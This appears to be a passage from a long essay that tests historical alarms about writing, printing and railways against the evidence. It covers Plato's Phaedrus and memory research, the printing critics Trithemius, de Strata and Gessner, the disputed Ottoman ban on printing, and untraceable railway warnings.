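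In *Writing Knowledge in the Soul*, Hatab (2007) argues that Plato was defending the "literate soul", mainly against oral poetry, which swept audiences along and left them no room to think critically. Hatab notices that Phaedrus can lure Socrates out of the city only with the promise of a book, and that Socrates does badly when he tries to improvise a speech. He thinks the methods Socrates recommends, such as defining terms and dividing a subject into its parts, come from reading and writing. Socrates even describes real knowledge as "written" in the learner's soul. On this reading, Plato disliked texts that were cut off from anyone who understood them, or that reached readers who couldn't understand them.

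Hatab's reading fits well with how much Plato wrote, but it depends partly on the idea that literacy made philosophy possible. The classicist Eric Havelock made the best-known version of that claim, and critics have called it naive technological determinism, according to *Poetry, Rhetoric, Philosophy* (1994), a dissertation that argues for a weaker version. If Greek philosophers could have learned to define and divide without reading, those methods are not evidence that Plato was defending literacy.

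In the 1968 essay *Plato's Pharmacy*, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida built his reading on *pharmakon*, the word Theuth uses for writing, which can mean either a remedy or a poison. Fowler translated it as "elixir", and Reginald Hackforth, in the version that appears in *Plato on Writing*, as "recipe". Derrida argued that Plato wanted to keep living speech apart from dead writing but could not, because he had to describe the best kind of speech as a kind of writing. Derrida was attacking a preference for speech that he found throughout Western philosophy, so his essay is little help in working out what Plato expected to happen to people's memories.

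The live-argument reading probably fits best, because it explains both the complaint about rhapsodes and Plato's choice to write conversations. In any case, no one in the dialogue asks the Greeks to give up writing.

### Whether other Greeks were alarmed

One other Greek, the public speaking teacher Alcidamas, attacked writing at length around 390 BC. Marina McCoy, in *Alcidamas, Isocrates, and Plato on speech, writing, and philosophical rhetoric*, treats the *Phaedrus* as part of a debate in Athens that included him and the speechwriter Isocrates. Some of Alcidamas's points closely resemble those in the *Phaedrus*. In *On the Writers of Written Discourses*, he compares written speeches to statues, which are pleasant to look at but cannot respond to events. He also thinks writing slows the mind, so a practised writer who has to improvise is like a freed prisoner who still walks as if in chains.

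On memory, though, Thamus expects writing to make people memorise too little, while Alcidamas objects that speakers who write their speeches have to memorise too much, word for word, and then fall silent in court when they lose their place. An improviser has to remember only the main points. Alcidamas had a professional interest in the matter, since he taught improvisation and was attacking rivals who taught people to write speeches. To anyone who might ask why he was writing himself, he replied that he did not condemn writing altogether but ranked it below speaking.

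Other Greek suspicions concerned particular uses of writing. In a review of Paola Ceccarelli's book on Greek letters, quoted by The Victorian Web, the historian Josephine Crawley Quinn says the Greeks associated letters with forgery, deception and tyrants. This distaste lasted long after letters had become ordinary. In *The Tyrant's Writ*, Steiner (1994) finds that fifth-century BC historians and playwrights portrayed writing as a tool of tyrants. In Euripides' *Hippolytus*, Phaedra kills herself and leaves a written tablet falsely accusing her stepson of rape. Her husband believes the tablet and can't question her. But in another of Euripides' plays, Theseus praises written laws for giving rich and poor equal justice.

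None of this amounts to public alarm that writing would destroy memory. The lack of recorded alarm is only moderate evidence that there was none, because people who could not write left no record of their views. Nobody knows how many Greeks could read, and *Oral Tradition and Written Record in Classical Athens*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes the evidence as "a sprinkling of casual facts". The surviving evidence suggests a dispute among a few teachers and philosophers, along with a general wariness of letters and decrees.

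### Whether people remember less

Thamus predicted that writing would harm both memory and wisdom, but people might memorise less without being any less wise. The blogger algon33 counts the prediction about memory as correct, and in one sense it plainly is. Rhapsodes performed Homer from memory, and hardly anyone does so now. People can still memorise long texts, as the many Muslims who learn the whole Quran by heart show, but writing has made this optional and most people don't do it.

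Psychologists call the use of outside aids to spare the mind "cognitive offloading", and the most famous study of it is about search engines. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported that people who expected to be able to look something up later remembered less of it, but remembered better where to find it. It also reported that hard questions make people think of computers. Two attempts to replicate this second finding failed. One, from 2018, is listed in FORRT's database of replications under *Google Effects on Memory*. The other is described in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* by the psychologist Guido Hesselmann, who told Nature that research on such ideas needs a higher standard. Neither attempt tested the claim about recall, which is the one that resembles Thamus's.

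Newer experiments do test that claim, with lists closer to what Plato had in mind. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025), 40 students typed out lists of words and used them in memory tests until they trusted the lists. For a final list of 48 words, the researchers warned half the students that the list would not be available. The other half, who found out only at the test, recalled fewer words by 2.28 standard deviations, a very large gap for a psychology experiment. They also recognised only 68 percent of the words, against 85 percent for the warned students. A second experiment with 40 more students gave almost the same results, with a recall gap of 2.44 standard deviations.

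The students who trusted the list also forgot which kinds of things were on it, such as fruit or dairy products. Earlier studies had found that people still remember this general information. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that people remember it when a list is short and has a single theme, but forget it when the list is long and mixed, as most real records are.

These results show that people don't bother to store what they think they have safely written down. Thamus feared something worse, that memory itself would weaken for want of practice. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) offer some evidence against that in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*. They had people copy patterns on a screen and later tested their memory of them. In an experiment with 172 participants, those who were made to rely heavily on the original remembered little of it. But when participants knew that a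 test was coming, much of the loss disappeared, so they could still remember when they had a reason to. Still, an experiment that takes an hour or so cannot show what a lifetime of relying on notes does.

Memory aids help much more than they harm, as long as they remain available. In *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026), 320 students did a long word-judging task and had to respond in a special way whenever certain words appeared. They responded correctly to 76 percent of these words with reminders on the screen and 24 percent without. When the experimenters promised reminders and then withheld them, students got 15 percent right, compared with 29 percent for students who had never expected any. This resembles the harm Thamus predicted, but the paper describes the evidence for it as equivocal, because the data were less than three times as likely if the loss was real as if it was not.

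Students who heard that reminders were only 50 percent likely kept thinking about the task more than those who heard that reminders were certain. When no reminders came, the data did not show them doing worse than the no-reminder group. People seem to rely on a record about as much as they trust it.

Memory aids also help some people more than others. Burnett and Richmond (2026), in *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, found that offloading narrows the differences between people. For someone with a poor memory, the benefits of writing things down outweigh the drawbacks.

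### Whether people became less wise

The larger charge cannot be tested directly, because no one can compare literate Greece with a Greece that never learned to write, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Hatab points out that readers can return to a fixed text, look over the whole of it and check whether its parts agree, which is hard to do with a speech. Alcidamas himself admitted that writing works like a mirror, in which people can see how far their thinking has advanced. Mathematics and science depend on people being able to check and extend what others wrote long ago.

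Thamus said that people who read without a teacher would think they knew more than they did. There is little laboratory evidence for this. *Between Alarms and Scheduling* reports an experiment in which people had to remember to send an email. Those with reminders were more confident that they would send it, and the paper raises the possibility of an "illusion of competence". But confidence about sending an email is very different from falsely believing oneself wise, and people who have set a reminder are usually right to be more confident.

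MindShift, an education news site, reports a 2021 study in which people who searched online for information learned less than people who read the same information on a screen. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that people who already know a lot are less affected by relying on the internet than people who know little. Socrates made a similar point about books, which he thought were useful for reminding people of what they already knew.

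If Thamus made a mistake, it was comparing readers with pupils who had a good teacher. Those pupils probably would understand more, but for most people in most centuries the alternative to a book was no teaching at all. Writing could give many readers an inflated opinion of themselves and still make a society much wiser.

### The four questions

The Phaedrus is contemporary evidence only for what Plato wrote. No record from Socrates' lifetime shows him making these criticisms of writing, and the scene in Egypt is probably Plato's invention. The critic is a character in a book by one of the most accomplished writers in Greece. At least one rival teacher shared some of the critic's concerns, but there is no sign that the public did.

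Thamus and Socrates had modest fears about writing. Thamus expected it to give people less practice at remembering and more false confidence, and Socrates disliked texts because they could not answer questions. Neither predicted the collapse of society or any danger to life.

People did memorise less, and most of them thought the trade worthwhile. The charge about memory was therefore not a false alarm but a real harm that society accepted. The charge about false wisdom is harder to classify, partly because people did something like what Socrates favoured. Plato's school, the Academy, used books, and Hatab thinks that its members read the dialogues together and discussed them. Schools and universities still use teachers as well as textbooks, and nobody knows how much less readers would understand without a teacher.

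## Printing: Trithemius, Filippo de Strata, Gessner and the Ottoman ban

Plato criticised writing centuries after the Greeks had adopted their alphabet, but the critics of printing were reacting to something new. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and within twenty years printers were working in Cologne, Basel, Rome and Venice. They cast letters in metal, arranged them into pages, and then reused them. In *The war against printing* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Alexander Lee quotes the scholar Benedetto Brugnoli, who reckoned that twenty men could now print more books in a month than a hundred could previously copy in a year.

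Lists of old fears often include four stories about the reaction to printing. In them, an abbot defends scribes against the press, a friar calls it a whore, a Swiss scholar warns of information overload, and Ottoman sultans threaten their subjects with death for printing. On the surviving evidence, only the friar tried to stop people from printing.

### An abbot in praise of scribes

Johannes Trithemius, the Benedictine abbot of Sponheim in western Germany, wrote *De laude scriptorum* (*In Praise of Scribes*) in 1492 to urge monks to keep copying books, as they had for centuries. In it he declared that anyone who gave up copying because of printing was "no true lover of the Scriptures". Techdirt's *The Inevitability Of Techno Moral Panics* quotes the line, without naming him, as an example of a fifteenth-century "technopanic", but Trithemius was addressing monks, not warning the public.

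In a passage translated in History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage*, Trithemius imagines a monk asking why he should copy books when he could buy a huge library cheaply. Trithemius answers that the monk is only trying to hide his laziness. He valued copying partly as a discipline that kept monks at useful work, and cheap books gave them an excuse to avoid it.

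He also had practical reasons. Scribes traditionally wrote on parchment, made from animal skin, which he expected to last a thousand years, while he expected a paper book to last two hundred at most. He thought printers would never print everything worth having, and that nobody would be able to find and buy everything they did print. Monks therefore had a duty, in his view, to copy obscure works that no printer could sell. He also thought they could make better and more beautiful copies than a press.

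Trithemius then took the treatise to a printer in Mainz, who published it in 1494. This was consistent with his other dealings with the press. He bought printed books for his abbey's library, and printers issued thirty editions of his own writings by the end of the century. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, concluded that Trithemius thought hand copying better in many respects but saw the press as a divinely inspired aid to learning, and called him "one of printing's most vigorous Renaissance advocates". History of Information calls the treatise "retrograde". Brann's view fits Trithemius's behaviour better, since he seems to have wanted both hand copying and printing, but it is odd to call him a vigorous advocate when he told monks that relying on printed books was lazy.

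Trithemius was wrong about the paper of his day, since printed copies of his treatise have lasted more than five hundred years. His worry had little to do with the press anyway, because scribes also wrote on paper and Gutenberg printed some of his Bibles on parchment. The number of copies mattered at least as much to a text's survival as the material. Ann Blair's *Too Much to Know* (2010), a history of how scholars coped with the growing mass of books, gives the example of an enormous encyclopaedia that the friar Vincent of Beauvais compiled in the thirteenth century. Researchers have found only two complete manuscripts. Copying such a long work by hand cost too much, and printers were the first to circulate all of it widely.

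But he was right that printers would not print every book and that somebody had to look after the rest. Good parchment did not protect books that nobody wanted to keep. After Henry VIII closed the English monasteries, the bibliographer John Bale found their books in the shops of grocers, soap sellers and tailors, as Madeline McMahon recounts on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*.

### The friar who wanted a ban

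Filippo de Strata did want to stop printing. He was a Dominican friar who copied sermons and biblical commentaries by hand in a convent on Murano, an island beside Venice. Between August 1473 and December 1474 he wrote a Latin address asking Nicolò Marcello, the Doge, or elected head, of Venice, to ban the trade. He attacked printing again in an Italian poem about twenty years later. His best-known line is that the pen is a virgin but "the printing press is a whore".

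The insults have probably helped the story to survive, but de Strata also gave reasons:

1. Printers were taking work from scribes. Many of them were German, and he thought they had come to Italy for that purpose.
2. Printed books were full of errors. Manuscripts had been rare and expensive enough for people to prepare them carefully, he believed, whereas competing presses rushed to be first. Readers who could barely manage Italian would buy the faulty texts and think themselves fit to teach Latin.
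3. Printers would sell whatever found a buyer, including the love poetry of Ovid and Tibullus and modern works that were worse.
4. Ordinary people would read the Bible in poor Italian translations. They had relied on priests to explain it, and now they would interpret it for themselves and drift away from the Church's teaching.

De Strata was not a neutral witness. He copied books himself, disliked foreigners, and wrote an elegy against organ music in church. But others shared parts of his case, particularly the complaint about errors. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the Florentine scholar Niccolò Perotti complained in 1470 that printed books contained so many mistakes that readers would be better off without them. In 1481 Gerolamo Squarzafico, who disliked the fall in book prices, published a complaint about illiterate printers and passed it off as a letter from a famous scholar who had just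 died. The archbishop of Mainz issued one of the first censorship edicts in 1485, partly to stop faulty printing and false claims of authorship.

These critics mostly wanted better printing. Erasmus, the most famous of them, complained in the 1520s that printers were filling the world with pamphlets and books that were "foolish, ignorant, malignant, libellous, mad, impious and subversive". Blair quoted this in the *Boston Globe* as a tirade that would be familiar to anyone worn out by the internet, and Shelf Awareness' *Life in 1500* (2010) repeated her remark to the book trade. Her book explains that Erasmus was commenting on the proverb "make haste slowly", and that he attacked bad printers partly to heighten his praise of a good one, Aldus Manutius of Venice. He blamed the flood of bad books on a lack of regulation. He also thought that even good new books could do harm by distracting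 people from the ancient authors.

Blair finds that most people at first greatly admired printing. De Strata's complaint about errors was common, but his request for a ban was unusual, and the Doge did not grant it. Venetian presses had produced 176 editions by the time de Strata wrote to him, and more than 4,000 by 1500, about one in seven of all the editions in Europe.

### Gessner's abundance of books

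Conrad Gessner, a Swiss physician and naturalist, is known in retellings for the phrase "confusing and harmful abundance of books". Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, traces it to the preface of Gessner's 1545 *Bibliotheca universalis*, where he called on kings, princes and the learned to solve the problem.

The *Bibliotheca universalis* was a catalogue in which Gessner tried to list every known work in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, including lost ones. He left the problem of too many books for rulers to solve. He cited the Roman writer Pliny, who said that no book is so bad that it contains nothing useful, and he refused to separate good books from bad because he thought readers should choose for themselves. Three years later he published a subject index so that readers could find the one or two useful works on a topic. He hoped the index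 would also discourage people from writing more useless ones.

The phrase comes from the opening of a very large printed book that Gessner offered as a remedy. Blair (2017) reports in *Humanism and Printing in the Work of Conrad Gessner* that Gessner hailed printing and libraries as crucial for passing learning on to the distant future. He earned part of his living from publishing, and he used his printed books to ask readers across Europe to send him material for the next ones. McMahon likewise sees Gessner's urge to preserve as being as strong as his distrust of bad writing.

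Vincent of Beauvais had made the same complaint in 1255, two centuries before Gutenberg, when he justified his encyclopaedia by citing "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory".

The psychologist Vaughan Bell opened a February 2010 *Slate* article with Gessner. In the text reprinted in Infostory's *A history of media technology scares, from the printing press to Facebook* (2016), Bell writes that Gessner described how the modern world overwhelmed people with data, and that this was "confusing and harmful" to the mind. The words "to the mind" are Bell's own and fall outside the quotation marks. Bell later mentions Gessner's "anxieties over psychological strain", but nothing that Blair reports from the preface concerns strain. Bell also mentions the catalogue, but does not say that Gessner meant it as part of the answer.

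The story spread and changed further. The Technology Liberation Front's *excellent slate article on techno panics fears of info overload* (2010) recommended Bell's article almost at once to readers interested in technology policy. Interviewed the same week on the American radio programme On the Media, Bell said that Gessner was "absolutely outraged" and wanted rulers to regulate the book trade. Blair says only that Gessner asked rulers to solve the problem, though he may well have had regulation in mind.

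In *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) present Gessner as worried about the young. They cite him as an example of complaints that the printing press was "corrupting people with bombardments of information". They date the complaint to 1565, the year he died, and cite Blair's 2003 article as their source. But Blair dates it to 1545 and writes about scholars trying to keep up with their reading.

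Protzko and Schooler's own research does not depend on Gessner. They surveyed 1,500 American adults and found that people were 56 percent more likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they had not grown up with it themselves. This is some evidence that unfamiliarity makes people suspicious, and so a reason to discount certain alarms, though Protzko and Schooler point out that it does not show that any particular technology is safe. Gessner does not fit the pattern, since he was born in 1516 and had known printed books all his life.

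Adrien Baillet is a better early example of someone who predicted disaster. In 1685 he warned that the daily growth in the number of books could return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome. Blair observes that writers of such warnings typically had a solution to offer. Baillet's was his own collection of verdicts on books, so a sceptic could fairly say he was promoting his own work. The collection reached nine volumes before he abandoned it.

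### The ban that nobody can find

According to the usual account, the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II banned printed books on pain of death in 1483, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and it lasted until 1727. People tell this story as a lesson in what a society loses when it gives in to fear of a new technology. They usually explain the ban by saying that Muslim authorities thought a machine would dishonour the Quran.

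In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traces the story of the ban to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Ottomans took it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians treated it as settled fact. Schwartz writes that the sources available today "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman sultans ban print?*, 2023).

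Nobody has found the text of either decree. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), a blog post later updated with long extracts from Schwartz's article, describes what she did find. The earliest report is in a book of famous lives that André Thevet, a French friar, published in Paris in 1584. He mentioned the ban in his chapter on Gutenberg to contrast Europe with the East, a century after the supposed date of the first decree. Schwartz considers him generally unreliable. By 1848 a writer in *Chambers's Edinburgh Journal* was repeating his dates without citing a source and adding that the Turks had obeyed out of "ignorance and fanaticism".

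Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who fought the Ottomans, lived among them as a prisoner and knew their language, denied that printing was banned. He wrote that the Turks did not print their books, but not because it was forbidden. He said they had told Christians and Jews who wanted to set up presses that they did not want to take away the copyists' living. Marsigli put the number of copyists in Constantinople at 90,000, which is hard to believe, but there were clearly a great many.

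An order by Sultan Murad III also fits badly with Thevet's claim that the decree forbade people even to use printed books. In 1588 Murad told his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been breaking open their shipments and paying little or nothing for the contents. It would be strange to protect imports of books whose use had recently been a capital crime. However, the order cannot show what Bayezid did, because a sultan's decree lapsed at the end of his reign, and Pearse thinks it has no real bearing on the question.

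The evidence for narrower restrictions is better. The French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay, whose book appeared in English in 1585, wrote that exiles from Spain and Portugal had set up presses in Turkey and printed in Greek, Latin, Italian, Spanish and Hebrew, but were "not permitted to print the Turkie or Arabian tongue". John-Paul Ghobrial suggests that this rule applied only to non-Muslims. Around 1560 Ogier de Busbecq, the Habsburg ambassador, reported that the Turks readily adopted foreign cannon but would not print, because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. His report is the nearest thing to a documented Ottoman fear of printing, but he was an outsider.

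The decree of 1727 survives in full. Sultan Ahmed III gave permission to print to Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, and to Said, an official of the grand vizier. They could print works on dictionaries, history, medicine, astronomy and geography, but not on Islamic law, theology, commentary on the Quran or the traditions of the Prophet. According to the decree, the two men had not asked to print on those subjects. The sultan appointed four scholars to check the proofs. He complained that wars had destroyed many books and that copyists had become careless, whereas a press could produce thousands of accurate copies. The Ottoman court, which had two and a half more centuries of printing to judge by, thus held nearly the opposite view to de Strata, who thought that printers were ruining texts that scribes had kept correct.

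Pearse concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect". He is right that the decree reads as though nobody had printed such books in the empire before. But if a prohibition had been the only obstacle, presses should have multiplied once Ahmed lifted it, and they did not. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, writes that printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century, and treats Müteferrika's press as an accident in a place that was not ready for it. Low demand, the copyists' interests and religious reservations together explain the delay better than a death penalty that nobody can document.

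Schwartz goes further and challenges the question itself. In *Book history, print, and the Middle East*, she explains that historians came to the subject from the study of European printing and therefore treated four centuries without much printing as a failure to be explained. She has a point, though it still seems reasonable to ask why a state that adopted cannon so quickly took so long to adopt printing.

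### Which fears came true

De Strata's predictions are easier to check than most because the Doge refused him and printing went ahead in Venice on a huge scale. He was right about the errors. In 1471 a printer in Bologna issued a very inaccurate edition of Ovid. Because it was the first printed edition of the poet's works, scholars treasured it and ignored a much better one that came out in Rome a few months later. Scribes made mistakes too, but a scribe's mistake began in one copy, while a printer's could go into hundreds on the same day.

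A printer could also correct hundreds of copies at once, and printers gradually got better at it. They corrected pages during the print run, though they still put the faulty sheets into finished copies. They added lists of errors, and an edition of Erasmus's *Adages* in 1528 was probably the first to give the page and line of each one. Some printers, like Aldus, were serious scholars. In 1513 Aldus published an edition of the *Cornucopiae*, a commentary on the Latin poet Martial that readers valued as the best Latin dictionary of its time. He numbered both sides of every leaf, perhaps for the first time in any book, so that readers could use the index. The *Cornucopiae* was written by Niccolò Perotti, who had wished that so many early printed books did not exist. The fear about errors was correct, and the people who complained helped to reduce the harm.

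Scribes lost their trade more slowly than de Strata expected. Collectors went on ordering manuscripts for decades, and Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan scribe who became a printer, went back to copying when his press failed. Printing was a precarious living too. Of about a hundred printing houses working in Venice up to 1490, only 23 were still active in the following decade. But the craftsmen who added coloured initials and headings to books soon found little work, and eventually so did most scribes. De Strata would have called this a harm, but society accepted it in return for cheaper books, as it later accepted the ruin of the handloom weavers.

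It is much harder to tell whether cheap books corrupted morals. Venice's Senate sometimes banned or burned books for indecency, which shows that printers sold some that shocked people. But the books Italian families owned most often were books of hours (collections of prayers), which they seem to have read daily. Engelsberg Ideas leaves the question open and advises against taking churchmen's complaints too literally.

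The number of books, which had troubled Gessner, kept growing. Surviving British titles number 416 from before 1501 and 4,373 from the next half-century, and by 1800 printers were producing about 8,000 a year. A French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century typically owned about sixty books, while Montesquieu, a magistrate in the early eighteenth, had more than three thousand. Europe did not fall into barbarism, so Baillet's alarm was probably false. Europe may have avoided that outcome partly because scholars took the problem seriously and produced better indexes, catalogues and book reviews. Nobody knows how badly learning would have fared without those tools, but few of the scholars who made them would have chosen to go back to fewer books.

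De Strata's most serious fear was that lay people would read scripture for themselves and abandon orthodoxy. In 1517, a generation after his poem, Martin Luther began the protest that split the Western Church, and printers spread his pamphlets and German Bible across the continent. Lee, writing in Engelsberg Ideas, finds some of the early complaints about printing almost hysterical, but says that printing undeniably helped spread unorthodox belief and, later, the ideas of the Reformation.

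It is harder to say how large a part printing played in the spread of Protestantism. Even if cities with early presses were more likely to turn Protestant, the presses might not have been the cause, because rich or literate towns might have attracted both printers and reformers. Comparing cities by their distance from Mainz would avoid some of this problem, because printing spread outwards from there and nearby cities tended to get presses earlier for reasons unrelated to their religious views. But this would work only if distance from Mainz did not affect religion in some other way, and it may have, since Luther wrote in German and most people in cities near Mainz spoke it.

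Printing was not enough by itself to make a city Protestant, because Venice had more printing than any other city and remained Catholic. More generally, Blair cautions that the effects of printing in Europe are hard to separate from those of newly recovered ancient texts, voyages to unknown lands and a religious schism, which arrived at the same time as printing there but not in China.

De Strata would have regarded the Reformation as a catastrophe that proved him right, while Luther regarded it as the recovery of the gospel. People who take neither side can still recognize the harm done by the religious wars that followed, which killed millions, although princes and armies had many other reasons to fight. This fear therefore clearly came true, but whether the outcome was harmful depends on whom one asks.

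Printing probably also contributed to the persecution of witches, a harm that none of these critics predicted. Around 1486 a printer in Speyer, in western Germany, issued the *Malleus Maleficarum* (*Hammer of Witches*), a manual by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer on how to identify, try and punish witches. Printers kept reissuing it until the later seventeenth century.

It is uncertain how far the manual caused witch trials, since printers had good reason to reissue it when interest in witches was already rising. The worst persecutions also came long after the first edition, in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when war, bad harvests and weak courts contributed. But the manual probably helped turn scattered local suspicions into a standard procedure that any court could copy. Courts across Europe executed around 45,000 people for witchcraft.

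De Strata would probably not have seen the danger in the *Malleus* if someone had shown it to him. He objected most to love poems and to Bibles in the hands of the unlearned, and he thought printing might have been tolerable if printers had sold only religious works. The *Malleus* was a religious work in Latin, and Kramer was a Dominican like de Strata.

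## Railways: untraceable warnings about speed and real dangers

Anyone can check the retellings of De Strata and Gessner against the books and manuscripts they left, but nobody has produced a document from the time for three of the best-known warnings about railways. In these stories, Bavarian doctors advised in 1835 that the speed of trains would cause a brain disease, the scientist Dionysius Lardner predicted that passengers would suffocate, and people believed that a woman's uterus would fly out of her body at 50 miles an hour. Victorian newspapers, medical journals and parliamentary papers do record plenty of other fears about trains, many of them about crashes, fires and injuries that really happened.

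### The Bavarian doctors

Germany's first steam railway opened in December 1835 and ran about four miles, from Nuremberg to Fürth. The story goes that Bavaria's royal medical board had advised the government to forbid it because rapid motion would give passengers *delirium furiosum*, a raving madness, and the sight of a passing train could do the same to bystanders. The board supposedly added that if people insisted on travelling, the state should at least hide the line behind a tall fence. Gizmodo Australia quotes this opinion as a real study.

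*Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994) traces the story through the history books to Heinrich von Treitschke, the first historian to cite it. Treitschke, a Prussian, used it to ridicule the small-mindedness of southern Germany. Joerges's footnote gives the title of an 1879 essay but the year 1889, when Treitschke published the volume of his German history that covers the 1830s, so he probably told the story in that volume. Even 1879 is more than forty years after the railway opened.

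Railwaymen were telling the story too. *Die ersten Aufnahmen neuer Erfindungen* ("The first receptions of new inventions") credits it to Muschweck, a Bavarian railway official who had sent a railway journal a list of foolish verdicts on trains. The text's old-fashioned German spelling suggests a date before about 1902. The fence is five feet high in Muschweck's version and six in the one Joerges quotes.

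Some of Muschweck's other examples are real. London's *Quarterly Review* did write that people would as soon let themselves be fired off on a rocket as trust a locomotive going twice as fast as a coach. The list dates this to 1819, but it appeared in 1825, in an article that supported railways and objected to extravagant promises of speed. A reader who looked up that quotation and found it would have been more likely to believe the one about the doctors.

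In 1920 the historian Franz Feldhaus questioned whether the medical opinion was authentic. Others then searched the Bavarian archives for it without success, and Nuremberg's transport archive eventually concluded that the opinion had never existed. The story survived because historians cited earlier historians, and each citation made it look better supported. Hitler repeated the story in *Mein Kampf* to mock experts.

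The opinion exists in two slightly different wordings, so both might have been translations of a lost Latin original. But Rolf Peter Sieferle, who studied German opposition to technology, found that doctors no longer wrote such opinions in Latin by then. A publication for the railway's 150th anniversary suggests that the story came instead from a barber, licensed as a second-class healer, who raged against the railway and warned that even watching a train go by could make people dizzy. Joerges wrote his essay partly as a satire on experts and sociologists, so not all of it is serious, but other historians agree with him that the search failed.

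One of them is Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, an article for the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. He calls the medical opinion a legend and describes the expert reports on railways that the academy's archive does hold. Joseph von Baader, an engineer who had qualified as a doctor, applied in 1815 for a patent on a railway system that relied mainly on horses. The academy asked three of its members to examine it:

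- Anselm Ellinger accepted that the invention was new and would work, but suspected that it would suit only certain districts.
- Maximus von Imhof thought parts of the design clumsy and the idea worth supporting.
- Julius Konrad von Yelin condemned it for mechanical faults and high cost, although nobody had directly asked him about cost.

Baader got his patent. Ten years later the state gave him 8,000 gulden for a test track about 250 metres long in the park of Nymphenburg Palace in Munich. Three academy members watched a demonstration in July 1826 and gave it their full approval, but would not say whether the system would work on a large scale. A committee of government officials concluded that railways could pay only in special cases. King Ludwig I, who had come to the throne in 1825, preferred canals.

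None of these experts worried that railways would harm people's brains. The officials badly underestimated what railways would do, so Bavaria is a poor example of experts exaggerating the dangers of a new technology.

### Lardner and the suffocating passengers

Dionysius Lardner was the first professor of natural philosophy and astronomy at what is now University College London, and a very successful public lecturer. People often quote him as saying that high-speed rail travel was impossible because "passengers, unable to breathe, would die of asphyxia". Hooniverse, a website about cars, found the line in a Californian newspaper column by an opponent of high-speed rail. Hooniverse reported that there is no record of Lardner holding this opinion, but added that it is the sort of thing he would have said. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* gives a version in which the passengers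 suffocate in tunnels, also without a source. The quotation remains untraced, though a source may yet turn up because Lardner wrote and spoke a great deal.

Lardner's actual argument about tunnels was a much milder complaint about discomfort. *Early British Railway Tunnels*, a doctoral thesis (Pragnell, 2016), describes an essay by Lardner that *The Times* quoted at length in January 1836, when hardly any steam trains yet ran through tunnels. Lardner compared two tunnels that steam trains did use. At Leeds, about 400 passengers a day went through a wide tunnel 700 yards long with three air shafts, and generally did not object. The Glenfield tunnel near Leicester was about a mile long and had only a single track. Lardner had often been through it behind a locomotive, and reported that even in a closed carriage "the annoyance is very great". He thought that passengers on a busy line would not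 put up with it, and wanted air shafts at least every 200 yards.

*People Once Believed That Women's Uteruses Would Fly Out On Speeding Trains* (Felton, 2021) quotes a passage from the medical journal *The Lancet* that may be closer to the origin of the suffocation story. The passage, written some years after the warnings it describes, says people were told that speeds of 20 miles an hour would be "fraught with danger to the respiration" and that fumes in long tunnels would suffocate them. Some people probably did voice such fears, but the passage mocks the fears and names nobody, so it is weak evidence of how many people voiced them. Techdirt's list of old panics includes a similar claim, that trains going faster than 20 miles an hour would asphyxiate passengers.

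Foolish predictions are easy to attribute to Lardner because he made real mistakes. He is said to have proved that no steamship could cross the Atlantic. By 1853 an American politician, Colonel Benton, was telling a version in which a steamer arrived just as the book containing the proof came off the press. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* replied that no such book existed and that Lardner had affirmed the opposite, citing page numbers.

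That defence was a little generous. According to reports of a talk in 1836, Lardner called a direct voyage between Liverpool and New York "perfectly chimerical", because a steamer could go only about 2,080 miles before it needed more coal. He thought steamers could cross in stages, but people retelling the story said he had ruled out steam crossings altogether. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel saw that bigger ships would solve the problem, because a ship's capacity for coal grows with the cube of its length, while the water's resistance grows only with the square. In 1838 Brunel's *Great Western* reached New York without stopping and had about 200 tons of coal left.

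The two men also quarrelled over Brunel's Box Tunnel, near Bath. Lardner is said to have warned Parliament that a train whose brakes failed there would reach 120 miles an hour and break up. Brunel reportedly answered that Lardner had forgotten friction and air resistance. Spartacus Educational's *Box Tunnel* attributes the figure to an unnamed MP instead.

Forgetting friction cannot explain the figure of 120 miles an hour. The tunnel is about 1.8 miles long and falls one foot in every hundred, a total drop of about 96 feet. Without friction, a train that starts from rest and descends a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 96 feet this gives about 54 miles an hour, and a train that entered the tunnel at 40 would leave at about 67. To reach 120 from rest, a train would need a frictionless slope of the same gradient about nine miles long.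 Either the critic made another mistake or later retellings exaggerated the figure.

### The flying uterus

The story about the uterus is much more recent. In July 2011 Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist at the chipmaker Intel, gave an interview to Ben Rooney of *The Wall Street Journal* about why some technologies cause moral panics. She said there had been "some wonderful stuff" in the United States about women's bodies not being designed for 50 miles an hour, including fears that their uteruses would fly out as they accelerated to that speed. She did not name a doctor or newspaper, or give a date.

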